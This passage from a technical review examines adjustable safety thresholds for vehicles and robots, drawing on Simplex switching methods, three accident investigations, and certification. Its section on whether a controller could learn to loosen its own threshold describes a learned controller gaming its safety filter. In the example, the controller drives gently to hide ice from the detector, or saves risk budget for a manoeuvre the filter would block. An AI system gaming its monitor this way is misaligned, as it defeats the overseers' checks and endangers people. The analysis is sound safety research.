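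If the target falls from 20 to 12 m/s instead, even a car that has settled exactly at 20 m/s is 8 m/s above the new target, and no dwell time can help. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) proves more generally that longer dwell times damp the disturbance from each switch but cannot compensate for modes whose targets are too far apart. Designers would have to bring the targets closer together, or lower the target in steps before the snow begins.

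Controllers that keep a memory of past measurements cause another kind of jump. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a small racing car with one controller for following another vehicle. If this controller kept running with no vehicle close ahead, it could accumulate meaningless errors and then respond wrongly when it took over. The software therefore freezes the memory whenever the controller's input is irrelevant.

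Designers can also smooth the handover by mixing the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies sudden transitions as a weakness of the Simplex architecture and uses a weighted average of the commands instead. But Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average command steers the machine straight at it.

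### Dwell time, hysteresis and slow loosening

A system near its threshold may also switch repeatedly between its main and backup controllers. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a simulation of two connected water tanks. The main controller kept the inflow high, and the backup closed the valve whenever the tanks were about to overflow, so control passed rapidly between the two when the tanks were nearly full. The water stayed below its limit, but on a real machine such switching would wear out the valve.

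A dwell time limits how often such switches can occur. Mao and colleagues apply a minimum dwell time to every switch, which also rules out infinitely many switches in a finite time. That minimum must be very short if it applies to tightening the threshold. With a dwell time of three seconds, a car that had just switched to its dry-road threshold could travel 60 m on ice before it was allowed to switch back. A longer dwell time is safer if it delays only the return to a relaxed threshold, though the machine may then be unnecessarily cautious for a few seconds after each alarm.

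Hysteresis uses a stricter condition for relaxing a threshold than for tightening it. Suppose the car stores a 50 m threshold for braking b of at least 4 m/s² and a 100 m threshold for anything weaker. It could switch to 100 m as soon as its cautious estimate of b falls below 4, and return to 50 m only when the estimate exceeds 5. An estimate that wavers between 4.2 and 4.8 then causes no switches. However, a car arriving from a slippery road keeps the 100 m threshold at b = 4.5, although 50 m would be enough. Neither switching point can safely be below 4. If the car tightened at 3 and relaxed at 5, it would keep the 50 m threshold as b fell to 3.5, where it needs 57 m.

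Pearce and colleagues tighten the threshold immediately but delay the return. Their racing car leaves its normal mode as soon as the laser scanner measures a distance of 1.2 units or less to something ahead. It returns only after six consecutive readings above 1.2, and any closer reading restarts the count. If the scanner missed an obstacle in 10% of readings and the errors were independent, it would miss six times in a row only once in a million. As with the road readings, errors are seldom independent, so the real protection is weaker. False detections lengthen the wait, to an average of about seven readings if 5% of readings falsely show an obstacle and 25 if 30% do.

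Jäger and colleagues use the robot's state, not a timer, to decide when to return control to the learned controller. The backup provably converges inside an ellipse around the path, and it keeps control until the robot is inside a smaller copy of that ellipse. The hysteresis ratio, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the copy. With a ratio of 0.25, the copy would be half as wide as the original. The researchers argue that their method needs no fixed dwell time because one proof of convergence covers every curvature in the design range. That proof applies only to the backup, so once the learned controller is driving again, safety depends on the filter's check in every cycle.

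The robot can also switch from one backup to another during a recovery, but only to one with a shorter maximum recovery time. With two backups, it can switch at most once per recovery, so it cannot alternate between them endlessly. It must also be heading back towards the path before it switches. These rules did not prevent the violations on the physical robot after direct switches to the faster backup, which suggests that limiting the number of switches does not make each one safe.

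Tightening the threshold at once is usually right, but it has drawbacks. In the lorry example, tightening comes too late to restore safety, although braking early still reduces the crash speed. The tighter rule can also leave the filter with no permitted action. False alarms matter more when every alarm takes effect immediately. With the ice detector described earlier, just over half of the "ice" readings are false, and each could make a car with a 60 m gap brake hard on a dry road.

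### Dynamic Simplex: switching at once and planning the return

Many Simplex systems avoid the problem of returning control by leaving the backup in charge once it takes over, even after the danger has passed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), an early alternative, retrained the neural network while the backup was in control, to make another intervention less likely, and then returned control to the network.

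*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different methods for switching to the safe controller and switching back. The switch to the safe controller has to be fast, so a small neural network estimates each controller's speed and risk of collision in the present situation. The researchers trained it on 111,800 short simulated drives with each controller. The decision to switch back may take longer because the car can continue under the safe controller in the meantime.

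To decide whether to switch controllers, the software uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of future choices and explores the promising ones in more depth. It runs 500 simulations covering the next three stretches of road. Separate models generate possible changes in weather, traffic, camera faults and alarms. The score rewards speed and penalises collision risk and repeated switching. It does not penalise switching to the safe controller, because a penalty could discourage a necessary intervention.

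Two monitors supply the alarms. One detects connected patches of black pixels and reports a blocked camera when they cover more than 10% of the image. The other compresses each camera image and reconstructs it. It reconstructs images poorly when they are unlike its training data, and a run of poor reconstructions triggers an alarm.

When the software switches to the safe controller, that controller may be unable to handle the car's current speed, so the software can slow the car as part of the switch. Only one controller normally runs at a time to save computing power, so the idle one must first run in the background until it has caught up with the car's current state. The software blocks the return to the faster controller at junctions and roundabouts and during lane changes.

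Luo and colleagues tested the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 30 runs on each of four tracks. The fast controller was a neural network that steered from camera images, and the safe one was an autopilot. The researchers compared Dynamic Simplex with one-way switching and with simple two-way switching, which always used the controller with the better current score. The table shows how many of the 120 runs ended without the car completing its track.

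| Camera fault | One-way switching | Simple two-way | Dynamic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 3 | 1 |
| Temporary | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| Permanent | 31 | 33 | 6 |

Nearly all the failures under one-way switching happened on a suburban track that the autopilot, the supposedly safe backup, never completed when driving alone. One-way switching hands control to the backup permanently, so it depends on how well the backup drives, and on this track the backup was the worse controller. On the other three tracks, one-way switching was reliable but slow. Without camera faults, its typical time on the motorway track was 565 seconds, compared with 427 for simple two-way switching and 362 for Dynamic Simplex.

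Dynamic Simplex improved on simple two-way switching mainly in reliability. The simple version returned control too readily when a camera fault was likely to persist or recur. Dynamic Simplex was more cautious, which sometimes made it slower. In the city centre without faults, it took 152 seconds instead of 129. When the cameras worked, it returned control less often than the simple version on all four tracks, for example 2.4 times per run instead of 4.5 in the city centre. With a permanently blocked camera, it returned control more often than the simple version on two tracks, so less switching alone does not explain its better results.

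Planning took 0.94 seconds on average, which would be far too slow for an emergency switch because a car at 20 m/s travels about 19 m in that time. With 100 simulations instead of 500, planning took 0.38 seconds, but the average safety score fell from 1 to 0.95. With 2,000, it took three seconds and the number of switches fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but journeys became longer. The rule against returning in difficult places made little difference on most tracks. On the motorway track, removing it reduced the typical time from 362 to 337 seconds but led to four failures in 30 runs, compared with none when the rule was in place.

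Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data-driven approach is not verifiable. The search can only account for events that its models generate, and the researchers built those models from the same simulator they used for testing. The autopilot also received the positions of traffic signs directly from the simulator, which would not happen on a real road.

### Tightening before a forecast change

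Dynamic Simplex uses forecasts to determine when to relax the threshold. A filter can also use them to tighten it early, as the car must before it reaches the ice. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes tightening early when conditions are about to change faster than the learned controller can adapt.

A neural network summarises recent driving as a point in an abstract space, where similar traffic conditions lie close together. Another network forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance A between the present and forecast points measures the expected change. Records from training show how large a change the controller has coped with before, meaning that its rate of safety violations soon returned to an acceptable level. A cautious percentile of those changes gives the controller's capacity,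 C. The filter then sets its threshold, the highest risk it accepts for an action, to

τ = τ₀ − λ × max(0, A/C − 1).

τ₀ is the normal threshold and λ sets how strongly the filter reacts. With τ₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.2 and C = 2, a forecast change of 2 or less leaves the threshold at 0.5. A change of 3 lowers it to 0.4, and a change of 6 to 0.1. If the proposed action is too risky, the filter substitutes the least risky one available. If no action meets the threshold, the filter uses a conservative fallback.

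Tomashevskiy tested this in a simulated motorway merge in which traffic density, the speed and aggressiveness of other drivers, and sensor noise changed at random. The same forecast could also adjust the reward during training, so Tomashevskiy compared each use alone with both together. The table shows the share of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten training runs.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change | Worst 1,000 steps |
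|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Adjusted reward only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The combination had the fewest violations in the first 1,000 steps, but its lead over the filter alone is within the margin of error. The filter alone did better in the other two columns.

The test provides little evidence about whether forecasting helped. Conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each period of 1,000 steps contained about 500 changes, and the first column does not isolate the moments after a change. Because the changes were random, no forecaster could predict when the next one would come. The comparison also did not include a filter with a fixed threshold, so the improvement may come from filtering alone. Tomashevskiy does not fully analyze driving performance, so it is unclear how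 much less progress the car made in exchange for the lower rates.

The principle still holds when changes are predictable. For the car, the time left before it reaches the ice matters more than the size of the change. At 20 m/s, a rough forecast that arrives 25 m before the ice is early enough, while even a correct one is too late at 10 m.

### What proofs can guarantee across switches

Pearce and colleagues prove that their switching software passes on exactly one command in every cycle, without delay or alteration. The command comes from a group of controllers whose own rules permit it at that moment, and the software chooses it based on the measurements received so far. These guarantees assume that engineers have already verified each group against its rules and that at least one group is usable in every situation.

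The car can crash even when the software switches modes correctly. The rule for the stopping mode depends only on distance, so that mode takes over at 1.2 units even if the car is going too fast to stop in that space. The rule for the cautious mode is better in this respect because it compares the braking command with the deceleration needed at the current speed and distance. A proof about the switching logic protects the machine only if the rules include the physical condition for entering each mode.

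In Maderbacher and colleagues' proof, the recoverable region is a set of physical states. It must contain no unsafe state, and the backup must be able to keep the system inside it indefinitely. When the learned controller proposes an action that would leave the region, the software tries to prove that the backup could also recover from the new state. If it succeeds, it adds that state and the states along the recovery to the region. Under the backup, every added state either leads back into the old region or belongs to a new set that the system never leaves, so the enlarged region has the same two properties.

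In one example, a quantity must stay between −3 and 8, and the verified region initially runs from −1 to 2. The learned controller proposes a command that would raise the quantity to 4. The software proves that the backup can recover from there and extends the region to 4. From 6, the original backup would keep raising the quantity past 8. The software searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the region, and finds that two "down" commands are enough. It adds them to the backup and extends the region to 6. If the software finds neither a proof nor a patch, the backup acts instead of the learned controller.

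On a simulated racing car, checking an action against the existing region took about 10 milliseconds, and a new proof took less than a second. If a machine can't finish a proof within the control cycle, the backup can drive while the proof runs, and the system can use the result later. Searching for patches is much slower. Ten simulated laps took four hours on one track and 18 on another, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing this work before deployment. The simulated car can change speed instantly, which makes recovery much easier than it would be for a car with inertia.

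The guarantee holds when the safe region grows and the physics stays the same. A machine already inside the region is still inside after it grows, which is also why the train filter accepts only tighter bounds on its unknown quantities. Ice shrinks the region and invalidates proofs that assumed dry-road braking, so the guarantee does not cover that kind of switch.

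## How context-dependent thresholds fail

A threshold that changes with context needs more to go right than a fixed one. The system has to identify the mode, the threshold for that mode has to be safe, and people have to know what to expect. The failures fall into five groups, illustrated here with the car on the icy road.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged mode | The sensors work, but the software draws the wrong conclusion | A classifier labels ice as dry road |
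| Wrong threshold for the mode | The software identifies the mode correctly, but the rule for it is unsafe | The stored value for ice is 60 m, and the car needs 100 m |
| Corrupted or influenced signal | The measurement is false, or something has changed what it measures | A faulty wheel sensor reports normal grip |
| Gradual loosening | Many small relaxations add up | The threshold shrinks from 100 m to 60 m over a winter without accidents |
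| Confusion about the mode | People cannot tell which threshold applies | The driver expects braking at 100 m while the filter is using 25 m |

The groups need different remedies. A better classifier reduces misjudgements, but it cannot correct a false signal or a wrong rule for the mode.

Investigators have described failures of this kind in detail for three accidents. In all three, engineers had written all the rules in advance, so no learned method had re-tuned the threshold. The first accident did not involve learned control at all. The accidents are evidence about safety functions that depend on context, but they provide no direct evidence about thresholds that a machine learns to adjust.

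### Air France 447: a stall warning that depended on airspeed

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigator, describes two ways in which the stall warning depended on airspeed.

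The angle of attack that triggered the stall warning was highest at low speed and fell as the Mach number (the speed relative to that of sound) rose above about 0.3. This was meant to warn pilots before the shaking that precedes a stall. At Mach 0.8, a normal cruising speed, the aircraft flies only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold. A second rule switched the warning off when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading and the designers wanted to prevent false warnings.

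About three and a half hours into the flight, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed displayed on the captain's side fell from about 275 knots to 60, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to alternate law, a mode that doesn't prevent a stall. The pilot at the controls raised the nose. As the aircraft climbed, slowed and began to fall, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Then the angle of attack passed 40 degrees, the measured airspeeds became invalid, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was losing about 10,000 feet a minute.

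About half a minute later, the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The angle decreased, the airspeeds became valid again, and the warning restarted. BEA found that at least twice the pilot reacted to the returning warning by raising the nose, which was the wrong response but silenced the warning. The 60-knot rule treated a very low airspeed reading as a sign that the angle could not be measured, but in this case the stall itself caused the low reading.

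BEA attributes the accident mainly to the blocked probes, the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall, not to the rule. It also criticises the pilots' training. The crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning before it began to cut out, and by then recovery was probably impossible. But the captain returned to the cockpit just as the warning stopped, and its repeated starts and stops probably made the situation harder to diagnose. BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

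Blocked probes can also cause the first rule to set the wrong threshold. In an example from the investigation, ice makes the instruments show Mach 0.3 when the true value is 0.8. If every valid reading were that low, the warning would use its highest threshold, the one meant for low speeds, in conditions that require one of its lowest. It would use the same threshold if there were no valid reading. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded only briefly, although the pilot's inputs should have triggered it for several seconds. BEA attributes the difference to the fall in measured airspeed.

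### Tempe: emergency braking that depended on who was driving

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that both worked when a person was driving and switched off whenever Uber's automated system took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

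Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the hazard remained after the delay, the system braked to its limit only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, so it braked least in the most urgent situations.

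The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It reclassified her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It also was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact and began the one-second delay. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s).

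The recorded speeds show how much the limits mattered. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22 m from the point of impact. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if the brakes had acted instantly. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have reached her at about 6.5 m/s. At the permitted 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 27 m to stop even without any delay, and the limit on how fast braking could build up would have lengthened that distance.

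Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when it first detected her. The real system might therefore have done worse.

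The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and the operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also found that switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them had removed a layer of protection. The car had correctly registered that the automated system was in control, but the rule for that mode was unsafe.

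After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency, worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, and kept Volvo's functions on in both modes. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in braking for false alarms, although it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25. The original reasons for the rule were real, but engineers could address them without removing the protection.

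### San Francisco: a response that depended on where the impact was

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi began to brake a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph. In a commissioned analysis published by Cruise (2024), the engineering consultancy Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably not have avoided the second collision either. The context-dependent rule governed what the taxi did after that collision.

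Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule its software used after a collision to choose between staying where it was and pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended on who else was involved, which part of the taxi had been hit and how severe the impact seemed. The rule was meant to limit further danger and disruption, such as from a car stopped in a traffic lane.

The taxi stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it. The software had estimated her position wrongly, so it classified the collision as a side impact and had the taxi pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software rejected the location. The taxi then moved forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her. Exponent noted that an attentive driver would have known the car had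 hit something and investigated before moving.

Misjudging where the impact had occurred was enough to make the software select the wrong response. Its classification of the woman was also unstable, but Exponent ruled out failure to recognise her as a person as an explanation, because after a collision the software treated everything that was not a vehicle in the same way as a pedestrian.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 units and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven just over five million miles in total before the accident, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault sooner. With the updated software, the taxi would have stayed stationary.

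### When a corrupted signal leaves the question open

Engineers can measure the rate of random sensor errors and cover them with a reserve, but a measurement corrupted by an attacker may be wrong in the harmful direction every time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when a monitor can still decide whether to hand control to a backup if an attacker has falsified some of the monitor's inputs. The paper studies mobile phone networks, but its reasoning also applies to machines that move.

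Suppose a car has three independent sensors for available braking, and at most one may be false. If two report 8 m/s² and the third reports 2, the true value must be 8. If the car has only two sensors and they report 8 and 2, it has no way to determine which is right. In general, to tolerate q false measurements, a system must be able to determine the true value from those left after any 2q are removed. Otherwise, two different states could fit the same data, each with a different set of q measurements assumed false. With three sensors and one possible fault, this means any single sensor must be enough by itself.

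The monitor has to determine only which side of the threshold the system is on, which is a less strict requirement than determining its complete state. Measurements that an attacker cannot alter also help. If they are enough to determine the side, the monitor still works even if all the other measurements are false.

When the data fit more than one state, the monitor can act on all of them, which is the same cautious rule as satisfying the threshold for every plausible mode. Al-Eryani shows that this rule does not let a dangerous state pass as safe, but an attacker can trigger the backup unnecessarily by driving the system close to the threshold. The proof that the 2q condition is sufficient assumes noise-free measurements, while the proof that it is necessary holds at any noise level.

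Having several sensors is not enough if one cause can affect them all. Air France 447 had three airspeed systems, and ice probably disturbed all of them. The two pilots' displays and the standby instrument each showed wrong speeds for 29 seconds to about a minute.

An attacker may not need to falsify anything. A phone can accurately report poor reception that its user has created on purpose, so authenticating the message does not help. Something similar happened without an attacker on Air France 447, when raising the nose lowered the measured airspeed and so switched off the stall warning.

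### Could a controller learn to loosen its own threshold?

A learned controller could influence its threshold in the same way. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward, and a looser threshold usually allows faster progress with fewer interventions. If the controller's actions affect the signal that sets the threshold, training may favour actions that keep the threshold loose. This can happen without the controller intending it or knowing about the filter.

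Road grip provides a plausible example, because gentle driving produces little wheel slip and therefore little evidence of ice. Suppose that on an icy stretch the detector reports "ice" 90% of the time when the car accelerates briskly, and 40% of the time when it accelerates gently. The car averages 10 m/s under the ice threshold and 20 m/s under the dry one. If the reward is one point per metre, the two styles earn:

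- brisk: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 points per second
- gentle: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 points per second

With a penalty of 10,000 points for a crash, the controller earns more by accelerating gently unless doing so causes at least one extra crash per 2,000 seconds of driving on ice. If it meets stationary lorries less often than that in training, it will learn a style that looks careful but keeps the filter from detecting the ice.

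The river-crossing robot of Feng and colleagues showed a harmless version of this behaviour. It had learned to seek the conditions that relaxed its limits, in this case by searching for the bridge. The designers wanted this because the bridge was really there. Their ban on choosing sensor readings by value blocks one harmful way to relax the limits.

The argument therefore applies only when the signal can be wrong in situations that the controller can bring about. If the threshold loosens only when the machine is in fact safer, a controller that seeks loose thresholds will also move the machine toward safer states.

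The experiments on adjustable filters described so far did not test the harmful version. They measured crashes, violations and rewards, but not whether controllers moved towards conditions in which the filter was wrong. A direct test would train two identical controllers, one with a fixed threshold and one with an adjustable threshold, in a simulator that records the true grip. If the detector missed more ice when the controller with the adjustable threshold was driving, that controller would have learned to exploit the detector's errors.

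### Loosening by small steps

A threshold can also loosen without any single bad decision. In the adaptive filter by Huriot and colleagues, the extra allowance can shrink to zero while the predictions do not overestimate safety. With the settings used earlier, this takes only 80 steps. The filter is then most permissive after a calm period, which may be little help in predicting the next stretch of road.

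Tomashevskiy's risk budget can loosen the threshold in a similar way. With the earlier budget of 10 for 100 steps, a car that takes no risk for 90 steps may take a risk of up to 1.0 in each of the last ten steps, which is ten times its starting threshold, unless the separate adjustment for traffic prevents it. The total stays within the budget, but all the risk falls in those ten steps. A controller trained under this rule could learn to save its budget for a manoeuvre that the filter would normally block.

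Organisations can loosen protection too. Uber at first put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. In autumn 2017 it combined the jobs, partly because a new tablet had made recording simpler. Volvo's emergency braking was off during automated driving and Uber's own system delayed braking, so the one remaining person became the main protection in an emergency. This protection was weak, since Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and added a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds.

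Before the Air France accident, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators knew that ice crystals could block airspeed probes. According to BEA, they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and none of the known events had led to a serious departure from the flight path. But crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. A run of incidents without harm can come from luck as well as from a sound margin, and a rule that relaxes the threshold after every quiet period will relax it in both cases.

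### When people cannot tell which mode applies

Thresholds that change create a further problem if a person has to take over. The two Air France co-pilots, who were alone in the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected, had practised stalls only at low altitude, where the margin below the warning threshold is larger than in cruise. The documentation did not explain how the stall warning worked or list its thresholds, and no instrument showed the angle of attack directly. Crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss stall warnings in cruise as false. Turbulence can briefly trigger the warning when the margin is only 1.5 degrees, so the people who depend on a threshold can lose trust in it even when it matches the aerodynamics.

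The cockpit messages did not explain the change of mode well either. One listed the protections as lost, although some remained. The flight directors, crossbars that guide the pilot's control inputs, vanished and reappeared several times without any action by the crew, sometimes in a different mode. BEA suggests that their return could have made their guidance seem valid. The autopilot, however, stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. BEA recommended reviewing whether the crossbars should also stay off until a pilot turns them back on, which would prompt the crew to check the mode.

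In Tempe, the system relied on the operator to intervene during the one-second delay but gave no signal when the delay began. Even a prompt signal would have left very little time to react. A mode that transfers responsibility to a person therefore needs to alert them early enough for them to act.

### Three proposed safeguards

An independent mode sensor would help when the system misjudges the mode or the controller influences the mode estimate. A car cannot change the air temperature by accelerating gently, so its filter could be set not to use the dry-road threshold near freezing, whatever the wheel signals indicate. This rule would also slow the car on cold, dry days, and it would not detect spilled oil in summer. A separate signal can also catch an error too late. The Cruise taxi stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software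 treated as a fault. That check did not depend on the mistaken estimate of the woman's position, but it did not trigger until 5.8 seconds after the impact.

A hard outer limit restricts how permissive an adjustable threshold can become, as the geometric cap does in AlphaAdj. Its benefit depends on where designers set it. If the car approaches the lorry on ice at 20 m/s while its filter wrongly classifies the road as dry, the normal 25 m threshold leads to a collision at about 17 m/s. If the threshold can never fall below 50 m, the impact speed is 14 m/s, and with a minimum of 75 m it is 10 m/s. Preventing the collision requires a minimum of 100 m, which is the same as the fixed rule. An outer limit also has to restrict the risky action rather than the protective one, unlike Uber's hard limit of 7 m/s², which restricted braking.

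Using the strictest threshold by default protects the system when the mode signal is missing. The A330's stall warning used its highest, least strict threshold when it had no valid Mach number. Using the lowest could cause false warnings during slow flight, when aircraft normally fly at larger angles of attack. For the 60-knot rule, a compromise would be to keep a warning on if its data disappear while it is sounding. In this accident, that would have prevented the nose-up inputs from silencing the warning, but it could occasionally let a warning continue too long.

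Some systems have no strictest option. A taxi that stays in a traffic lane after a collision may be hit again, while one that pulls over may drag a person. Staying put is the better default when someone could be under the car, but the software must then confirm that nobody is there before moving the car. Hard braking can also cause harm. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the test cars were driving themselves. The NTSB does not attribute those collisions to unnecessary braking, but frequent false alarms would add to the risk of being hit from behind.

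### Fixed thresholds fail too

The accidents also involved fixed limits that did not fit the conditions. Regulators had approved airspeed probes for a range of icing conditions that they chose in advance, without knowing enough about the clouds aircraft would fly through. BEA found that most of the reported losses of airspeed readings in cruise had occurred outside that range, and that the approval tests did not represent conditions at high altitude. The probes on the Air France aircraft met stricter requirements than the standard, but ice crystals probably still blocked them.

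Uber's braking limits were also fixed, and were the same for a doubtful radar echo as for a person in the road. A rule that allowed full braking whenever a collision with a person was likely would have depended more on context and would probably have been safer.

A fixed stall-warning threshold might not have been better on the A330. On some aircraft, such as the A320, the threshold is often independent of Mach number and set for low altitudes. If the A330 had used its low-speed threshold at all speeds, the warning in cruise would not have come before the shaking began.

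Three accidents cannot show which kind of threshold fails more often. Investigators study flights and drives that went wrong, and do not count the times a context-dependent threshold prevented harm. A fair comparison would need failure rates for similar machines using each kind of threshold in the same conditions, including conditions that neither threshold's designers expected.

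## Verifying and approving a threshold that changes

To approve an adjustable threshold, reviewers need evidence about the boundary in each mode, the estimator that identifies the mode, and every transition between modes.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs and whether the models behind it match reality. Verification can show that the car's filter applies the 100 m threshold whenever the estimator reports ice. Validation checks whether 100 m is enough on the ice drivers will meet. Certification then determines whether the system conforms to the standards for systems of its kind.

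### Counting the cases

A machine with ten operating modes needs ten thresholds and has 10 × 9 = 90 possible transitions, because each mode can change into any of the other nine. Engineers have to count both directions because going from dry road to ice is a different problem from going back. The mode estimator can also make 90 kinds of mistake, since it can confuse each mode with any of the other nine.

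The number of modes and transitions grows much faster when a mode is a combination of separate conditions. Rain, ice, fog, darkness, worn tyres, a heavy load, a trailer and people nearby are eight yes-or-no conditions. If they are independent, they give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. There are 2,048 transitions if only one condition can change at a time, and 65,280 if any combination can follow any other.

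Engineers can often prove a threshold safe, but they usually have to test the estimator that identifies the mode. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses a mode less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 independent tests without a miss. Repeating this for each mode takes 30,000 tests for ten modes, and 768,000 for 256 combinations. Thousands of overlapping readings from one drive would not count as independent tests.

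### Three ways to reduce the work

If thresholds can be ordered by strictness, only half the transitions between them need checking. The car's 25 m, 50 m and 100 m thresholds are ordered, because any gap that is safe on ice is also safe on a dry road. A correct switch to a less strict threshold therefore never makes the current state unsafe. With ten ordered modes, only 45 of the 90 transitions need checking, those that tighten the threshold. Of the 90 ways the estimator can mistake one mode for another, 45 cause unnecessary caution and 45 can cause a crash. Some modes cannot be ordered, such as the delivery robot's left and right bends, whose regions overlap without either containing the other.

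A common safe core is a set of states that are safe in every mode. If the machine always enters the core before changing mode, engineers need only one proof per mode, or ten proofs for ten modes, each showing that the machine can reach the core from anywhere in that mode's region. For example, a factory robot could stop in a position that is safe for both production and maintenance. This works for declared modes because the machine can delay the change until it has reached the core. It does not work when the machine cannot delay the change, as when a vehicle meets black ice.

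A proof can also cover a range of parameters. The formula v²/2b holds for every positive b, so engineers do not need a separate proof for each road surface. The eight conditions affect the car's threshold only through the braking b, the prediction error σ and the reserve k, so one proof for all permitted values of these quantities replaces 256 proofs.

Engineers still have to show that the software converts each combination of conditions into sufficiently cautious values. Suppose that worn tyres alone reduce b from 8 to 6 m/s², and rain alone reduces it from 8 to 5. If the software multiplies the two effects, it gets 3.75 and sets a threshold of about 53 m at 20 m/s. But if worn tyres float on standing water and b falls to 2, the car needs 100 m to stop. Testing the 28 possible pairs of conditions would reveal this interaction, but not one that occurs only when three conditions combine.

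### Frozen and updatable mappings

A mapping from mode to threshold is frozen if the designers fix it before approval. The threshold still changes during operation, but only as the approved table or formula specifies. If the table contains 25 m, 50 m and 100 m, reviewers can examine every threshold the filter can use.

An updatable mapping can change in service. After a winter of driving, the software might calculate from its braking records that 85 m is enough on ice, and replace the 100 m entry. An updatable mapping is harder to approve because, after such a change, the tests of the 100 m threshold are no longer evidence that the system is safe. Reviewers have to assess the update procedure and every threshold it could produce from data that nobody has collected yet. That data may also be unsuitable, because gentle driving reveals little about grip. If each car updates its own mapping,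 engineers investigating a fault in one car cannot assume that the others use the same thresholds.

Designers can limit these difficulties by restricting what an update may do. They could verify every value from 100 m to 130 m for ice beforehand and let the software choose only within that range. Or they could require a proof for each change, as in the adaptive train filter, where reviewers can approve one proof and the statistical rule that supplies its bounds. More conventionally, the manufacturer can collect the records, test a new mapping and distribute it as a software update, so that each version stays fixed while it is in use.

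### Guarantees that depend on runtime checks

A conditional safety certificate ties a guarantee to conditions that the machine checks while it operates. For the car at 20 m/s, a certificate might guarantee that it can stop within 55.5 m if three conditions hold:

- The available braking is at least 4 m/s², which accounts for 50 m.
- The brakes respond within 0.2 seconds, which adds 4 m.
- The typical prediction error is at most 0.5 m, which adds 1.5 m with k = 3.

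If the braking estimate falls below 4 m/s², the guarantee no longer holds. The filter could then use another certificate that assumes braking of only 2 m/s² and requires a gap of 105.5 m. This helps only if the car already has that gap or gets the warning early enough to slow down.

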